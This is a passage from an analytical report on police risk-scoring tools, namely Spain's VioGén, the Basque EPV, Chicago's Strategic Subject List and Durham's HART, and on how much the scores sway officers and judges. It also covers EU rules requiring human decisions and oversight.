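The officer who completes the form should check the woman's account against other sources, such as neighbours, relatives and medical reports. The officer also grades some indicators, such as physical violence, which can be mild, serious or very serious. Officers who hesitate between two grades should choose the higher one, and they should treat any attempted strangulation as very serious, even if the woman needed no medical care.

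The manual tells officers to let the woman describe events freely and to ask direct questions about the indicators only when necessary. Actual interviews can be cruder. A 2024 New York Times investigation, carried by The Star, describes an officer near Madrid clicking through 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. The police accepted the resulting "low risk" rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

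The software gives each indicator a fixed weight and adds up the weighted answers, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms. The weights are secret. Before 2025 the total placed each case in one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Since 2019 a second calculation, the H-scale, has estimated the risk of homicide. It can raise a case from one of the three lower levels to medium or high without any action by the officer.

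### What each level brings

The police must provide certain measures at each level and may add others. The table lists the main required measures under the 2025 order. Each level also includes the measures for the levels below it.

| Level | Main police measures | Next reassessment if nothing new happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by telephone or in person | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
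| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school; checks that he obeys court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent, random surveillance of his movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection for her and intensive surveillance of him | Within 72 hours |

Officers use a different form for reassessments, which also covers signs of improvement, such as the man keeping his distance. In the 2020 version, they record how much danger the woman thinks she is in and whether they agree with her. If she reports a new attack or he breaches a court order, they complete the original form again.

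### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

Under the 2020 manual, officers may raise the automatic result (*al alza*) when they have information that justifies it. The 2025 order has the same rule for first assessments and reassessments. Its general definitions are looser and let officers "modify" the result and make the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. But officers must make that decision under the order's specific rules, which provide only for increases.

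An officer can still lower the risk level without formally overriding it, by changing her answers on the form. She can complete the form again as information arrives until the case file goes to court, for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. Some of Virginia's pretrial officers changed answers in a similar way to get the recommendation they wanted. Spanish police can also stop monitoring a case at any level if, for example, the man is in prison and cannot reach the woman.

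The one-way rule is based on the judgment that leaving a woman unprotected is a worse mistake than protecting one who would have been safe. This is reasonable, but if the system wrongly rates a woman as extreme risk, the officers who guard her around the clock are unavailable to others. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, told The New York Times that his province gets about 20 new cases a day and could not possibly protect every victim.

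### Where the 95% figure comes from

The claim that officers keep the automatic level 95% of the time appears in almost everything written about VioGén, with several different origins.

| Where the figure appears | Origin given |
|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) | A 2014 study |
| Eticas' *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022) | "Our data", with a reference to Zurita Bayona (2014) |
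| The New York Times investigation (2024) | Officials |
| The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) | A 2014 study |
| Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions* | The Eticas audit |

The audit took the figure from officials and did not measure it independently. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the one from the 2014 study, so citing both the audit and the study may count the same evidence twice.

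If they were, the figure describes a form that police stopped using long ago. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the tool's developers, police were still using a version completed by 2010 when work on a replacement began in 2014. The replacement came in 2016 and the H-scale in 2019. The H-scale now makes some of the increases that officers would once have had to make themselves, so the rate of manual changes may be different today.

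### What the 95% figure proves

Even an accurate, current figure would measure only how often officers keep the automatic risk level. An officer might keep it for several reasons, and each implies that the score had a different amount of influence.

| Why the officer keeps the level | How much the score changed her decision |
|---|---|
| She would have chosen the same level herself | Not at all |
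| She thinks it is too low but trusts the software more than her own judgment | A great deal |
| She thinks it is too low but has no time to reconsider it, or no colleagues to provide more protection | Hard to say, because the shortage would also have limited her without a score |
| She already put her view of the danger into her answers | Probably little |
| She thinks it is too high but may not lower it | A great deal, because of the rule and not because she trusts the score |

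The fourth reason is that the officer who may override the score also judges some of the indicators behind it, such as whether a man's jealousy is extreme or his threats serious. Most of the American tools differ from VioGén in this respect, because their scores rest mainly on court records. Suppose medium risk starts at 10 points and a case stands at 9. An officer who is worried about the woman and expects a medium score may mark a doubtful indicator as "present". The score then reaches medium, and the officer has no reason to override it.

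The ban on lowering the level also inflates the agreement rate. For example, if officers considered the level right in 85 cases out of 100, too low in 5 and too high in 10, they would raise the 5 but have to leave the 10 unchanged. They would keep the automatic level in 95 cases while agreeing with it in only 85. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both describe the officers' power as one to increase the score. If the rule was the same in 2014, all the changes in the study were increases, and nobody knows how many officers would have preferred a decrease.

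Still, there are reasons to suspect that some officers defer to the software. An officer who fears blame should want to raise levels, because the mistake that reaches the newspapers is a woman killed after the police sent her home. But officers seldom raise them. Two explanations fit that low rate equally well. The score itself may protect officers from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police work, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Or officers may be avoiding the compulsory work that a higher level creates. According to a police union, some are already responsible for more than 100 victims.

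Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts. The ministry has rarely given academics access to its data. A trial that hid the score from some officers would be hard to defend ethically. Officers could instead record the level they would choose before the software shows its own, as Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, has suggested for such systems in general. Every woman would still get a score, and researchers could count how often officers abandoned their first choice. This would add little work, since officers must already comment on the woman's own estimate when they reassess a case.

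### Women with low scores who were attacked again

According to the ministry's figures, 247 women were killed by a current or former partner between 2007 and 2024 after a VioGén assessment. That is about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence. The ministry refused to disclose their risk levels, so The New York Times used reports that a judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022. These gave the levels of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had been rated negligible or low risk.

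The correct share is therefore 55 of 98, or 56%. Sanz Gallardo gives it as 55 of 247, or 22%, but that total includes 149 women whose levels are unknown. Including them makes the tool look much better than the evidence supports.

The 56% is alarming, but the score could still be informative, because most women have low scores. In 2024 about 83% of women with active cases were classified as facing little risk. If the score were unrelated to homicide, about 81 of the 98 women would be expected to have low ratings, but only 55 did. The comparison is rough, since the killings happened over many years and the 98 cases were not a random sample. The ministry also objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

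Repeat attacks are more common than killings, so they are a better test of the ratings. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The two groups are in the right order, but one in seven is a high rate for a group labelled "low". The New York Times gives no rates for the higher levels. Those rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because the police protect those women more, and a high score that leads to effective protection will look like a false alarm.

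A 2017 study by the ministry's own team found AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch. The lower figure is typical of American bail tools, and the upper one is better than most of them. The government also reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, but this before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall is due to the score.

### A police score in court

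Police send the VioGén result to the judge and prosecutor, so a rating designed to allocate police protection can also affect a court order. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, told police that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a judge for a restraining order, but the judge refused, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and to protect her.

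AlgorithmWatch reports a similar case in Castellón in 2018. A mother who had recordings of her husband's threats asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, and seven months later the father killed both girls.

In both cases the judge also gave other reasons, so it is impossible to know whether the score decided the matter, as with Loomis's sentence. But a judge should be an independent check on the police assessment. If the judge treats the score as separate evidence that a woman is safe, a police error can pass through both safeguards. The score is usually based mainly on the woman's account, so it will be too low if fear kept her from telling the police everything.

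Not all judges rely on VioGén in this way. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that it is one of many things she considers. Unlike the police, she can depart from the score in either direction, and she sometimes grants orders to women rated at negligible or low risk and sometimes finds no danger in cases rated medium or high.

The BBC was reporting on Lina, who went to the police in Benalmádena in January 2025 and was rated medium risk. That rating meant her follow-up was due within 30 days, instead of the seven days required for high risk. A different judge refused her a restraining order, and it is not known whether the score influenced that decision. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner.

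### The case for a standard form

Defenders of VioGén compare it with earlier police practice. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who advises the programme, told The New York Times that investigations used to be "based on the experience of the policeman". An inexperienced officer on a night shift might not know that a man's suicidal thoughts are a warning sign. With the form, every officer answers a question about them. Two officers who enter the same facts also get the same risk level, and the system sends reminders to check on the woman again. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, values it for following each case closely.

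These advantages are plausible, and even VioGén's critics accept the need for a standard system. But the formula is consistent only in how it scores the facts entered, and a specialist may learn about threats that a hurried colleague misses. A woman identified only as Luz told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too ashamed to tell them everything. After a specialised lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme.

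In 2018 Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not take up the offer. Eticas then carried out an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, using public records and interviews with women who had survived abuse. More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% had been told their risk level. The interviews are useful evidence of what happens in police stations, which official data barely cover.

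The audit's claims about the algorithm are less certain because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit for that reason, although the ministry had withheld the data. Eticas also claims that the system limits "extreme" ratings to the number the police have the resources to handle. The 2025 order contradicts the idea that this happens automatically, because the cutoffs stay fixed while the system is running. Officials could still have considered police resources when they chose the cutoffs, but only someone with access to the ministry's records could check.

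The audit recommends that officers add a written justification to every score. This would not favour agreement with the tool, as Kentucky's duty to explain only departures does, and it would record the officer's reasoning. But many officers don't have time for this, so those in busy stations would probably write a stock phrase.

### The 2025 reform

The government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new order was due to take effect on 30 June. Officials described VioGén 2 as a long-planned update, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another New York Times report, published in The Star. Its best-known change is the removal of the "negligible" level, which was supposed to mean a risk no greater than that of the general population. The order acknowledges that some women given that label later suffered serious attacks.

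The change also affects when police can stop monitoring a case. Under the 2020 rules, they could stop monitoring a negligible-risk case without contacting the woman again, as long as no court order was in force and the circumstances did not suggest danger. These cases now count as low risk. Before police can close a low-risk case in the usual way, they must have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the court's first decision.

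The order also requires officers to tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it, and to agree a personal safety plan with her. If officers comply, a woman whose level seems too low will at least know there is something to dispute. When a reassessment raises her level, the police must inform the judge and prosecutor. The 2016 rules also required them to report a decrease, but they no longer have to.

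Sanz Gallardo, a legal critic of the system, thinks the reform aims to give officers more room for judgment. It asks them for more information about each case, but their power to override the result is unchanged. Her main concern is that a judge who receives a risk category without knowing how the system produced it cannot assess the danger independently, which she argues conflicts with European duties of human oversight. Her article is a legal analysis and gives no data on how women have fared under VioGén 2.

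Any future evaluation will need to account for the new labels. Because the "negligible" rating no longer exists, the number of women killed after receiving it will fall to zero even if police protection does not improve. A fair comparison would combine the old negligible and low levels, then check whether repeat attacks in that group became less common.

### The Basque Country: a score without an explanation

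Basque police have used a different tool, the EPV, since 2009. It has 20 items, and the police send the score to the judge with their report. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) re-examined the developers' figures for 1,081 men whom women had reported for violence. The police had classed 269 of them as severe aggressors. The table shows how the original version of the tool classified them at the recommended cutoff of 10 points.

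| Police classification | EPV: severe | EPV: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (269 men) | 129 | 140 |
| Less severe (812 men) | 151 | 661 |

The tool missed 52% of the severe cases. Its overall accuracy was 73%, slightly worse than the 75% it would have achieved by calling every man "not severe". A cutoff of 8 would have caught about 46 more severe aggressors but produced about 133 more false alarms. Valdivia and colleagues argue that the developers should not have tried to balance the two errors, because missing a dangerous man is worse. Their argument is strong, but the table shows only how well the EPV sorts men by the violence that police already knew about, not how many of the 140 men later attacked anyone.

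Judges get less information from the EPV than from VioGén. A VioGén report lists which indicators the officer marked as present, absent or unknown, though not their weights. The EPV gives Basque judges a score with no explanation. If the police could not answer some questions, a later version of the EPV fills the gaps with averages, and the judge is not told.

Valdivia and colleagues describe a case in which a judge disagreed with the score. A woman they call María had reported her former husband, and the EPV rated the risk as low. He had made no death threats, but he was following her and her daughter, waiting around their home and ringing the entryphone. The EPV did not count this behaviour, but the judge considered the risk high. VioGén's form has an indicator for harassment, so the same behaviour would at least have added to its score.

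The judge used relevant information that the tool lacked, which is the best reason for an override. But the account comes from a single judge, and Valdivia and colleagues do not report what happened to María afterwards. The judge also said that defence lawyers can use a low police score to argue against restrictions, and that repeated attempts to find out what the scores were based on had failed. Some Basque judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures, so they have little time to question a score that nobody in court can explain.

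## Chicago and Durham: police scores with an officer making the final decision

Chicago's police department sent its commanders the names of people at high risk of becoming murder victims and let the commanders decide what to do, whereas Spain's VioGén system requires the police to take set measures at each risk level. People on Chicago's list had more recorded contact with the police and more arrests for shootings than similar people who were not on it, but there was no clear difference in how often they were shot. In Durham, in north-east England, a tool forecast whether people under arrest would reoffend, and a custody officer then decided how to deal with them. Durham's police compared officers' forecasts with the tool's, but appear never to have published how seeing the tool's forecast affected officers' decisions.

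### What the Chicago list ranked

Chicago's Strategic Subject List began as a ranking of possible victims. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated its first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The model, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, used only records of who had been arrested together. A person had a first-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the victim. More links meant a higher score, and recent links counted for more.

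A central police unit reviewed the scores and changed the list using its own intelligence. In March 2013 the department sent 426 names to the commanders of its 22 districts.

Even the 426 people on the list were unlikely to be killed within a year. Three became homicide victims (0.7%), about twice the rate among other arrestees linked to a victim (64 of 17,754, or 0.36%). The article's discussion misprints the second rate as 0.036%. Chicago had 405 homicides in that period, so the list included fewer than 1% of the victims.

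### What commanders did with the names

The department expected commanders to choose a suitable response for each person, preferably from its existing gang programmes, but gave them no specific guidance. In seven districts, officers went looking for listed people, usually at home. In ten, commanders told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, especially if the person was acting suspiciously. The other five combined the two approaches. Only one district formally offered help, with the commander or a deputy visiting people together with a charity that coordinates services for former offenders.

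Senior officers paid the list little attention. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for their results, and in more than two thirds nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, even though those people were likely victims.

The list gave officers a score but no recommendation, so they had nothing to override. Leaving the decision to them did little to limit the score's influence, because nobody had defined how they should use it.

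### What happened to the people on it

The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to find similar people who were not on it. There were some because districts with few high scorers had listed people with lower scores, and the central unit had left out some high scorers elsewhere. The researchers started with the 17,754 linked arrestees and gave more weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, criminal record, earlier police contact and score. The weighted group was statistically equivalent to about 273 people. Its average score was still lower than that of the listed people (209 against 269), so the researchers also adjusted for this difference.

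| Outcome in the following year | Listed people relative to similar unlisted people (1 = no difference) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | Yes |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | Yes |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | Yes |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Unlikely |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | Yes |
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | Unlikely |

The "no effect" result in the first row is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its margin of error runs from a fall of about 60% in shooting victims to a rise of about 75%. Citywide homicides fell after the list appeared, but they had started falling months earlier.

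Officers fill in contact cards when they stop or talk to people, so the increase in cards is the most direct evidence that the list changed police behaviour. But officers may just have recorded these contacts more often, without stopping or talking to listed people more than before.

The result for shooting arrests is based on only nine listed people and five in the matched group, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The extra contact did not explain the result. Police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This may have helped them solve cases or drawn them to names they already knew. The study counted arrests rather than convictions.

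Another possible explanation is that the central unit, which used police intelligence to decide who went on the list, favoured people whom officers already suspected of violence. Those people would probably have had more shooting arrests anyway. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce this kind of bias but not eliminate it.

### What the inspector general found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two of the programme's six versions. These versions predicted whether someone would be either the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, but not which. They used facts such as age at latest arrest, weapons arrests and earlier gunshot injuries.

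The programme scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Peter, the invented shoplifter, would have been among them. Although the programme was partly meant to find future victims, it did not score people who had been shot but had no arrest record.

The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a score might not reflect two years of arrests or two years without any. A small share of the records contained obvious errors, such as crimes dated after the person's death. Arrests counted towards the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person.

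Many of the people using the scores misunderstood them. The only training material for commanders described an earlier version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, whereas the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed members. An officer who believed this estimate could treat having any score as evidence against someone.

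Written orders allowed commanders to use the scores as one of ten possible criteria for selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, though several senior staff thought the scores were used only to choose people for visits offering social services. Under the department's rules, a person who had received a visit could also face more serious charges after a later arrest, even if they had never been convicted.

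From March 2015, officers quoted scores in arrest reports, where other agencies could read them. The county sheriff's office had a data-sharing agreement, and prosecutors sometimes received records containing defendants' scores, although police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Every sworn officer in the department could look up a score, and nobody monitored who did so or why.

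The programme ended on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. It had received $3.8 million in grants, but the department had no plan for continuing without them and had not obtained the model from the university. The Chicago Office of Inspector General told the department to remove the scores from its databases. Because officers without scores still have to choose whom to watch, it also recommended checking whether their other ways of identifying people at risk were supported by evidence.

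### How Durham's tool made a forecast

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was used at a more clearly defined moment, when a custody officer decides what to do with someone under arrest. Urwin's (2016) thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, describes how HART worked and tests its accuracy. Sheena Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who built HART, supervised it. The evaluation was therefore not independent, although it reports the tool's weaknesses in detail.

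HART is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the suspect is under 25 and has a violent record, that ends in a forecast. HART had 509 trees. Each drew on a random selection of cases from about 104,000 earlier custody events, and on random selections from 34 facts, most of them about past offending. Each tree voted for one of three forecasts for the next two years:

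- High risk meant a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence.
- Moderate risk meant an offence, but not a serious one.
- Low risk meant no offence.

The forecast with the most votes won. One suspect received 248 votes for high, 242 for moderate and 19 for low, and so was rated high risk. The police did not arrest the suspect again in the next two years. An officer who saw only the label would not have known how close the vote was.

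Suspects with a moderate forecast were eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that addresses problems such as addiction or homelessness and spares people who complete it from prosecution. Those with low or high forecasts could not join, according to the WIRED UK article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. Yet Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, wrote that the tool would not restrict custody officers' options. If the eligibility rule was strict, an officer who disagreed with a "high" forecast probably could not have offered that suspect a place.

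### A deliberate lean towards "high"

Durham police decided that the worst mistake was a low forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence, and the developers designed the model to avoid it, even though this meant more false alarms. Urwin tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000.

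| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

About two thirds of the high forecasts were wrong. That error rate could be acceptable if a high forecast only led an officer to look more carefully at the case, but it is harder to defend if the forecast barred someone from Checkpoint.

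The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* quotes Barnes as saying the system was 98% accurate at avoiding the worst error. This means a serious offence followed only about 2% of low-risk forecasts. By the same measure, a tool that rated everyone low risk would have scored 88%, because only 119 cases in 1,000 led to a serious offence. HART also rated 49 of those 119 as moderate risk, which would have made them eligible for Checkpoint.

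Even some of the serious offences in the table never led to a conviction. Urwin describes three of the 108 cases in which a low forecast preceded a serious offence. In two, the police arrested the suspect but took no further action, and in the third a court acquitted the suspect. Three cases are too few to show how common this was, but they show that HART was partly predicting whom the police would arrest.

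### Officers' forecasts against the tool's

In autumn 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts in 888 cases without seeing HART's. They rated 6% of suspects as high risk, while HART rated 15% as high risk. Officers agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high forecasts. Urwin suggests officers chose "moderate" to avoid a serious mistake in either direction.

The officers' and the tool's forecasts matched in 56% of cases. Both were "moderate" so often that about 45% would have matched by chance.

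The officers had not seen HART's forecasts, so the 56% is only a baseline for measuring its influence, and the other 44% were not overrides. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported a plan to give officers access to HART in a random selection of cases. No results on HART's influence seem to have appeared. Urwin told MPs in December 2017 that officers did go against the forecasts, but added, "I cannot give you the figures".

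Durham police published a comparison of accuracy for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was right in 53.8% of cases and officers in 52.2%. It also reports that HART identified 89.8% of the people who returned for a serious offence, and officers 81.2%. The officers' 81.2% is hard to believe. If about 12% of suspects returned for a serious offence, as in 2013, officers who rated 6% as high risk could have identified at most about half of them.

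HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time, which was not much more accurate than the officers or a tool that always forecast "moderate", which would have been right in 48% of the 2013 cases. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, calls HART's accuracy no better than flipping a coin. That is too harsh, since a random choice among three categories would be right a third of the time, but the comparison with always forecasting "moderate" is fairer.

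Officers and HART were about equally accurate but often disagreed, so they must often have been right about different people. An officer who knew when to trust HART's forecast could have been more accurate than either. But the 62 US bail judges mostly lacked that skill, and Durham's published figures don't show whether its officers had it.

### Postcodes and a checklist

One of HART's 34 predictors was the first part of the suspect's postcode. Its developers recognised that this could create a feedback loop. If police concentrate on areas with many high-risk forecasts, they will make more arrests there, and a later version of the model trained on those arrests will link the areas with higher risk. By late 2017 the force was removing this predictor but planned to keep a second one based on postcode.

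Fair Trials also objected to the neighbourhood profiles Durham bought from the data company Experian, with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". HART did not use race directly, but using a profile labelled "Asian Heritage" comes close to doing so. Deleting the postcode field would not remove the information in these profiles.

Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, used the experience to write ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms. The table lists the checklist's questions in shortened form.

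| Heading | What a police force should ask |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the discretion to decide? |
| Lawful | Is the use necessary and proportionate, and did the police obtain the data lawfully? |
| Granularity | Are the categories detailed enough, and the data good enough? |
| Ownership | Can the force inspect and change the code? |
| Challengeable | How will people learn that the tool played a part, and who audits it? |
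| Accuracy | Can the force check the accuracy regularly and justify the errors? |
| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can an expert explain how each fact affects the result? |

Chicago would have failed several of these tests, because the department did not hold its own model and most versions were not evaluated. But the first question is only whether officers may depart from the tool. None of the eight headings requires a force to measure how often officers do so, or whether doing so improves decisions. Dillon Reisman of the AI Now Institute similarly told WIRED UK that auditors need to know how people act on a tool's output as well as how its code works.

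The checklist is also voluntary. Sayer (2025), in *RUDI*, calls it one of the most comprehensive frameworks available but says police still lack national guidelines for developing algorithms.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. The force said refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal standards took too many resources. Three years earlier, the police inspectorate had concluded that wider use of the technology would probably be cost-effective, according to the UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*.

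### Decisions that leave no record

A custody decision is about one person at one time and has a recorded result, such as a charge, release or a place on Checkpoint. If the force also stores the forecast, a reviewer can compare it with the decision and later check for new arrests. But the record is useful only if someone examines it. Fair Trials obtained figures showing that HART assessed 12,200 people, some of them several times, and produced 3,292 high-risk forecasts. Durham has not released how many of these people it charged or diverted, so outsiders cannot check whether officers followed the tool.

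Police may have no records to release of how officers use scores on the street. Suppose a Chicago officer looks up a man's score and then drives past his house twice a week, or thinks of him first after a shooting nearby. The officer may not have to record either. If a second officer sees the same score, correctly decides that it is out of date and leaves the man alone, that decision may go unrecorded too. Without these records, a reviewer can't calculate how often officers agreed with the scores, let alone tell whether those who ignored them were right.

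Contact cards fill only part of this gap. They record that an officer spoke to someone, but not necessarily whether the score was the reason, and they leave out people whom officers chose not to contact. Chicago could have learned more by logging each search for a score and requiring officers to note on the card whether they had seen one. The department would still have needed to withhold some names at random to find out what officers would have done without the list.

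Police attention that leaves no record can still affect later scores. An officer who watches a man more closely because of his score is more likely to find a reason to arrest him, and in Chicago's later models certain arrests raised a person's score. The file would then contain the arrest and the higher score, but no record that the first score had helped lead to the arrest.

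## European Union: laws against deciding on a score alone

Durham's police chose to leave the final decision to a custody officer. In the European Union, the law often requires a human decision and bans some crime predictions. Two of these rules depend on the word "solely". The AI Act also requires human oversight, but this requirement will not apply to police and court tools until December 2027 at the earliest. None of these rules requires a police force or a court to measure how much scores change its decisions.

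### Two meanings of "solely"

*Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts use personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may authorise such decisions by law if the person can at least obtain human intervention. Under such a law, someone might have to ask for a human review after the decision has harmed them.

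The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, restricts the tool itself. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate, for example, a person's behaviour, reliability or movements. Recital 42, in the act's preamble, lists nationality, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. The ban does not apply to a tool that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

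In Article 11, "solely" concerns who decides, so the ban does not cover a decision to which a human made a real contribution. In Article 5(1)(d), it concerns the evidence behind the prediction, so an officer's careful review cannot make a forecast lawful if it rests only on a man's age, address and car.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind courts, add that a developer cannot escape the ban by including a trivial fact. Any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The Commission gives the example of a police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high rating, and considers it likely to be illegal. Chicago's first list also scored people by their links to others, but it predicted who would be killed, and Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions that someone will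 commit a crime.

Bail tools are harder to classify. When police arrest Peter, the invented shoplifter, they have evidence about the shoplifting. But the score predicts what he will do next, while the exception refers to his "involvement" in a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the exception as covering reoffending too. That is plausible because another part of the act regulates tools that predict reoffending, which would make little sense if the act banned them all. But the Commission leaves cases outside the exception's exact wording to be assessed individually, and no one can be sure how a court would treat a score based mostly on age and old arrests.

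### Which duties apply in December 2026

Police and court tools that the ban does not cover may still be on the act's list of high-risk uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The list includes police tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, offending or reoffending. It also includes court tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives domestic violence risk tools as an example of a high-risk use. Some listed systems can be exempted from the high-risk duties if shown to pose little danger, but the European Commission explains that these tools cannot, because they involve profiling.

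This description fits Spain's VioGén if VioGén counts as an AI system. The act covers software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A checklist with fixed weights may fall under this exclusion, even if its developers used statistics to choose the weights. The same doubt would apply to most of the American tools if a European court adopted them. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers automated processing of every kind, whether or not it counts as AI.

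*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems a few days before they were due to start. Legislators cited late technical standards, late appointment of national authorities and rising costs.

| Rule | Start date | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | National laws due by May 2018 | Applies |
| AI Act, ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or traits | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
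| AI Act, high-risk duties for new police and court tools | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | Postponed |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for tools that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 | Not yet in force |

The last row covers tools in service before the high-risk duties begin, so delaying those duties also enlarged this group. A police force that introduces a tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the tool's design before then. National authorities can fine breaches of the ban up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Each country decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, including the police.

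The most relevant of the postponed duties is human oversight, set out in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online. The company or agency that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

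Awareness of automation bias may achieve little, since warnings about a tool's limits did not change people's bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticize the law for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness when automation bias is partly caused by the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A software company cannot change a Spanish officer's caseload or working conditions. Other provisions, also postponed, do require the police force to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

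Article 14 could also conflict with VioGén's rule that officers may raise a risk level but not lower it. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", though only as far as this is "appropriate and proportionate". Spain could argue that the rule is proportionate because a woman might be killed if an officer wrongly lowered her risk level.

### Three officers and one word

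In a hypothetical example, three officers, Ana, Berta and Clara, each use a score to help them handle 100 reports of domestic violence. The example shows how much the meaning of "solely" in Article 11 depends on facts that a case file may not contain.

Ana signs every score without opening the file. Her decisions are solely automated by the standard regulators apply to a rule similar to Article 11 in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. Regulators have rejected the literal reading of that rule, under which it does not apply if a human formally makes the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and from the British regulator that rubber-stamping does not count.

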